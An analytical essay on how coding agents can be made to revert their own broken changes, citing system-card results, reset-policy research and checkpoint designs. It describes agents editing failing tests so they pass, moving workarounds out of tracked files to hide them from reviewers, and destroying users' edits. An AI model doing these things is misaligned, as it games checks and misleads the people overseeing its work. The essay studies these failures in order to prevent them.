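All three groups measured edits relative to the broken code they gave the model. This makes sense when the code is sound apart from a small fault. But when an agent has broken the code itself, the current code contains its mistake, and the same measure can favour keeping that mistake.

Suppose the agent changed 50 lines to make the parser return a number, and the three callers need 12 lines of changes to accept it. Restoring the parser would undo those 50 lines, and a safer speedup might take another 10.

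| Repair | Lines edited from the present code | Lines changed from the code before the task |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the callers | 12 | 62 |
| Revert and start again | 60 | 10 |

Penalizing edits relative to the current code would train the agent to build on its mistake instead of reverting it, and the worse the mistake, the stronger the incentive. The penalty therefore has to measure changes from the code as it was before the task, while allowing for changes colleagues have made since. None of the three studies trained an agent on a long task in which it could break something, notice and revert the change, so nobody knows whether the preference for small edits would carry over to reverting.

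Designers must also decide which changes count. Counting every line would discourage agents from writing tests, many of which are useful. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in code that agents had successfully repaired. The agents' new or strengthened tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, while the project's existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. But if no changes to test files counted, the agent could edit the three failing tests without penalty. A better rule would exempt new tests and count changes to existing ones.

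A penalty on files also gives the agent a reason to put its workaround elsewhere. It could, for example, store a conversion rule in a database or in a setting outside the project. The files would then look tidy, but the program would still depend on the mistake, and a reviewer reading the patch would find it harder to see why.

### OpenAI's training with a simulated user

OpenAI has trained its coding models on a related problem, leaving the user's changes alone. It noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits during a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes training in which a second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent was rewarded for not reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program telling the agent to ask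 the user about conflicting edits before proceeding.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) had described the same training three months earlier, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) had also described it for GPT-5.2-Codex.

An agent that never reverts anything earns this reward in full. It has to learn separately to remove its own changes, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports training for that too. After long tasks, agents had to revert their own work while protecting the work of a simulated user. The card gives these scores, where higher is better:

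| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions and worse at reverting. Its score for preserving the user's work also fell. An agent that reverted nothing should have preserved that work, so training doesn't seem to have simply made the model avoid reverting. OpenAI does not explain why these two scores fell or define them precisely. Both models had been through the simulated-user training, so the comparison can't show what that training did.

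GPT-5.5's large improvement is consistent with the new training having helped, although the model also improved in other ways. If the scores are the share of tests passed, it still failed to revert its own work perfectly in almost half of them. The tests used long and difficult records of work, so an agent would probably do much better at undoing a change it made to a parser two minutes earlier.

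This is the most direct published test of whether an agent can undo its own changes and keep the user's. It appears to measure whether agents can do this when the task requires it, not whether they choose to revert after breaking something. In the equivalent part of the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gives results for avoiding overwrites but not for reversion. The 0.52 result is from April 2026, and newer models may have improved on it.

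### A policy trained to return to the start

Training agents to undo their work is older than coding agents. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to practise a task repeatedly without a person putting everything back after each attempt. In simulation, they trained a forward policy (a rule for choosing actions) to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting state.

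The system also used the reset policy to block actions in advance. Before the forward policy acted, the system estimated how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. If the estimate was too low, the system cancelled the action and let the reset policy take over. In a small grid world, raising the minimum estimate from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the solution. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the method learned more slowly than ordinary training but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets.

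A coding agent could use the same idea by estimating, before it runs a command, whether it could restore the project afterwards. But the method requires a reversible way to complete the task, so it would block an invoicing agent's most important action, sending invoices. Returning to the starting state would also erase a colleague's recent edits, a problem that doesn't arise for a robot alone in a simulation.

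### Removing unneeded code at the end

Designers can also let the agent work without constraints and reduce its footprint afterwards. Goel and colleagues compared several ways to do this on patches that already passed their tests. In the self-audit, they asked the model that had written a patch to justify each block of changes and drop those it couldn't. In test-based pruning, a program removed one block at a time and restored it if a test failed. The program could use only the tests available to the agent, not the benchmark's hidden ones.

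| Method | Removed code that was really unneeded | Unneeded code found | Patches that still passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Removing only what the audit and both sets of tests rejected | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

Pruning found almost twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of the wrong removals involved behaviour that no available test checked. Each removal is a small revert checked only by the tests, so this is good evidence that passing tests are not enough to justify a revert. The methods ran on different sets of patches, so small differences between the rows are unreliable.

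The 89.1% figure overstates how safe pruning was. The program never removed the last block of code from a patch, so it could not change the 1,468 of the 2,495 patches that had only one block. It broke roughly 272 of the other 1,027, or about a quarter of the patches it could have changed.

Stopping the agent when its own tests first passed would have done little to reduce unneeded code, because most of it was already there. In runs where the agent kept editing, the average share of needed code was 0.710 when the tests first passed and 0.700 in the final patch.

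Goel and colleagues also wrote an instruction that more directly addresses whether to revert a mistake or build on it. It tells the agent to save a checkpoint before an experimental edit and, if the idea turns out to be wrong, to "revert that edit before trying the next idea". They predicted that this and a final self-audit would remove at least 20% of the leftovers from debugging while changing the success rate by no more than one percentage point. They never ran the experiment, because debugging had left so little code in the successful patches. That reason was sensible if the aim was tidier patches, but reverting each failed idea might also help an agent succeed more often, and the study left out the failed runs, which could have benefited most.

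### Automatic checkpoints

A checkpoint tool saves an agent's work without the agent having to remember to do it. The best evidence for such a tool is the AgentRewind experiment, in which agents completed more tasks when they could restore their files and context and keep a note. The agents decided when to go back, but a designer could instead make the program restore the last checkpoint whenever a test fails.

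That rule would cause many needless reverts. An agent can fail tests partway through a sound change, such as renaming a function, and the program would revert the change before the agent could finish. Flaky tests would also trigger reverts. If a project has 1,000 tests and each has an independent 0.01% chance of failing for no reason, 9.5% of test runs will contain a false alarm (1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>). Rerunning the failed tests before restoring anything would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but it would also let through some real bugs that appear only occasionally.

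The program should therefore wait until the agent reports that a step is complete, then compare the results with those from before the step. This gives the agent some control over when the rule applies, and the rule would never apply if the agent never reported a step as complete. Limiting the time or the number of commands between comparisons would prevent that.

Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy evidence. The failed version, the error messages and any corrupted data may be the only clues to the cause. A Git revert keeps the faulty commit in the history, but restoring a snapshot of the whole folder replaces everything in it. Before restoring, the program should copy the faulty files and the test output to a location the restore won't overwrite.

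An automatic revert can also hide an error from the user. If the faulty parser had already led to late fees, the tests would pass again after the restore, and nothing would prompt anyone to issue refunds. The program should therefore list each restore in the agent's final report, along with any commands that had effects outside the folder.

### A limit on failed repairs

A limit on repair attempts lets the agent try to correct its change a few times and then forces a revert. People set similar limits in advance to avoid sticking with a failing project. No published experiment seems to have varied such a limit for coding agents. The nearest evidence is from Eysenbach and colleagues, whose system called for a manual reset after the reset policy had failed *N* times. With a higher *N*, the robot needed fewer manual resets but spent more time stuck in states it could not recover from. They recommend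 setting *N* according to how burdensome a manual reset is.

A calculation can help set the limit on how many corrections a coding agent tries before reverting. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the fault is a small slip, which each correction has a 50% chance of fixing, and a 30% chance that the whole approach is wrong and no correction will work. A correction takes 10 minutes, and reverting and starting again takes 40. Another correction is worth trying if its chance of success is above 10/40, or 25%.

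| Corrections that have failed | Chance that the fault is a small slip | Chance that the next correction works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 35% |
| 1 | 54% | 27% |
| 2 | 37% | 18% |
| 3 | 23% | 11% |
| 4 | 13% | 6% |

The agent should revert after two failed corrections. If starting again took 100 minutes, another correction would need a 10% chance of success to be worth trying, and the agent should revert after four. A fixed limit of two would then discard some changes that one more edit would have saved. The right limit depends on the task, but the chance of success falls quickly in either case, so even a rough limit should prevent the longest runs of failed repairs.

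However, a limit on repairs counts only failures. If the agent rewrites the three callers and all the tests pass, it has succeeded on its first attempt and the limit never applies. The same is true if it edits the failing tests so that they pass. The limit therefore helps with agents that keep failing, but not with agents that successfully build on a mistake. To catch those, the program would also need to limit what a repair may change, for example by requiring approval before the agent edits any file that its original change didn't modify.

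### A fresh agent to judge the repair

A second agent could decide whether to accept a repair or restore the old code. This may help, because Khullar and colleagues' study of self-attribution found that models were more lenient towards their own bad patches straight after writing them than in a new conversation. When Goel and colleagues had models audit their own patches, the models missed almost two thirds of the unneeded code. The same leniency may partly explain this, but the study can't confirm it because no patches were audited by a different model.

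A fresh agent may still judge poorly if it only reads the code. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, models that judged finished work this way did barely better than guessing. The reviewer should be able to run the program and write its own tests. Yu and colleagues' system has a second instance of the model approve each rollback, but it also keeps notes about earlier failures, so its results may not be due to the review.

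Even a fairly good reviewer would order many needless reverts if most repairs were sound. Suppose 20 of 100 repairs are bad, and the reviewer rejects 70% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones. It rejects 14 bad repairs and 12 good ones, so almost half of its rejections are mistakes. The reviewer also doesn't know why the first agent made the change. Giving it the first agent's explanation would help, but a persuasive explanation could bring back the bias that using a fresh agent was supposed to avoid.

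A reasonable compromise is to have the reviewer form an initial judgement from the user's request, the original code, the repaired code and the test results, and only then read the agent's explanation. The original code matters most for catching repairs that build on a bad change. A reviewer that saw only the latest edits would find three callers that correctly handle numbers. If it also saw the old parser, it could check whether they need to handle numbers at all. But if the reviewer is the same model as the agent, it may share the misunderstanding that caused the breakage and also fail to look for a fourth caller in another project.
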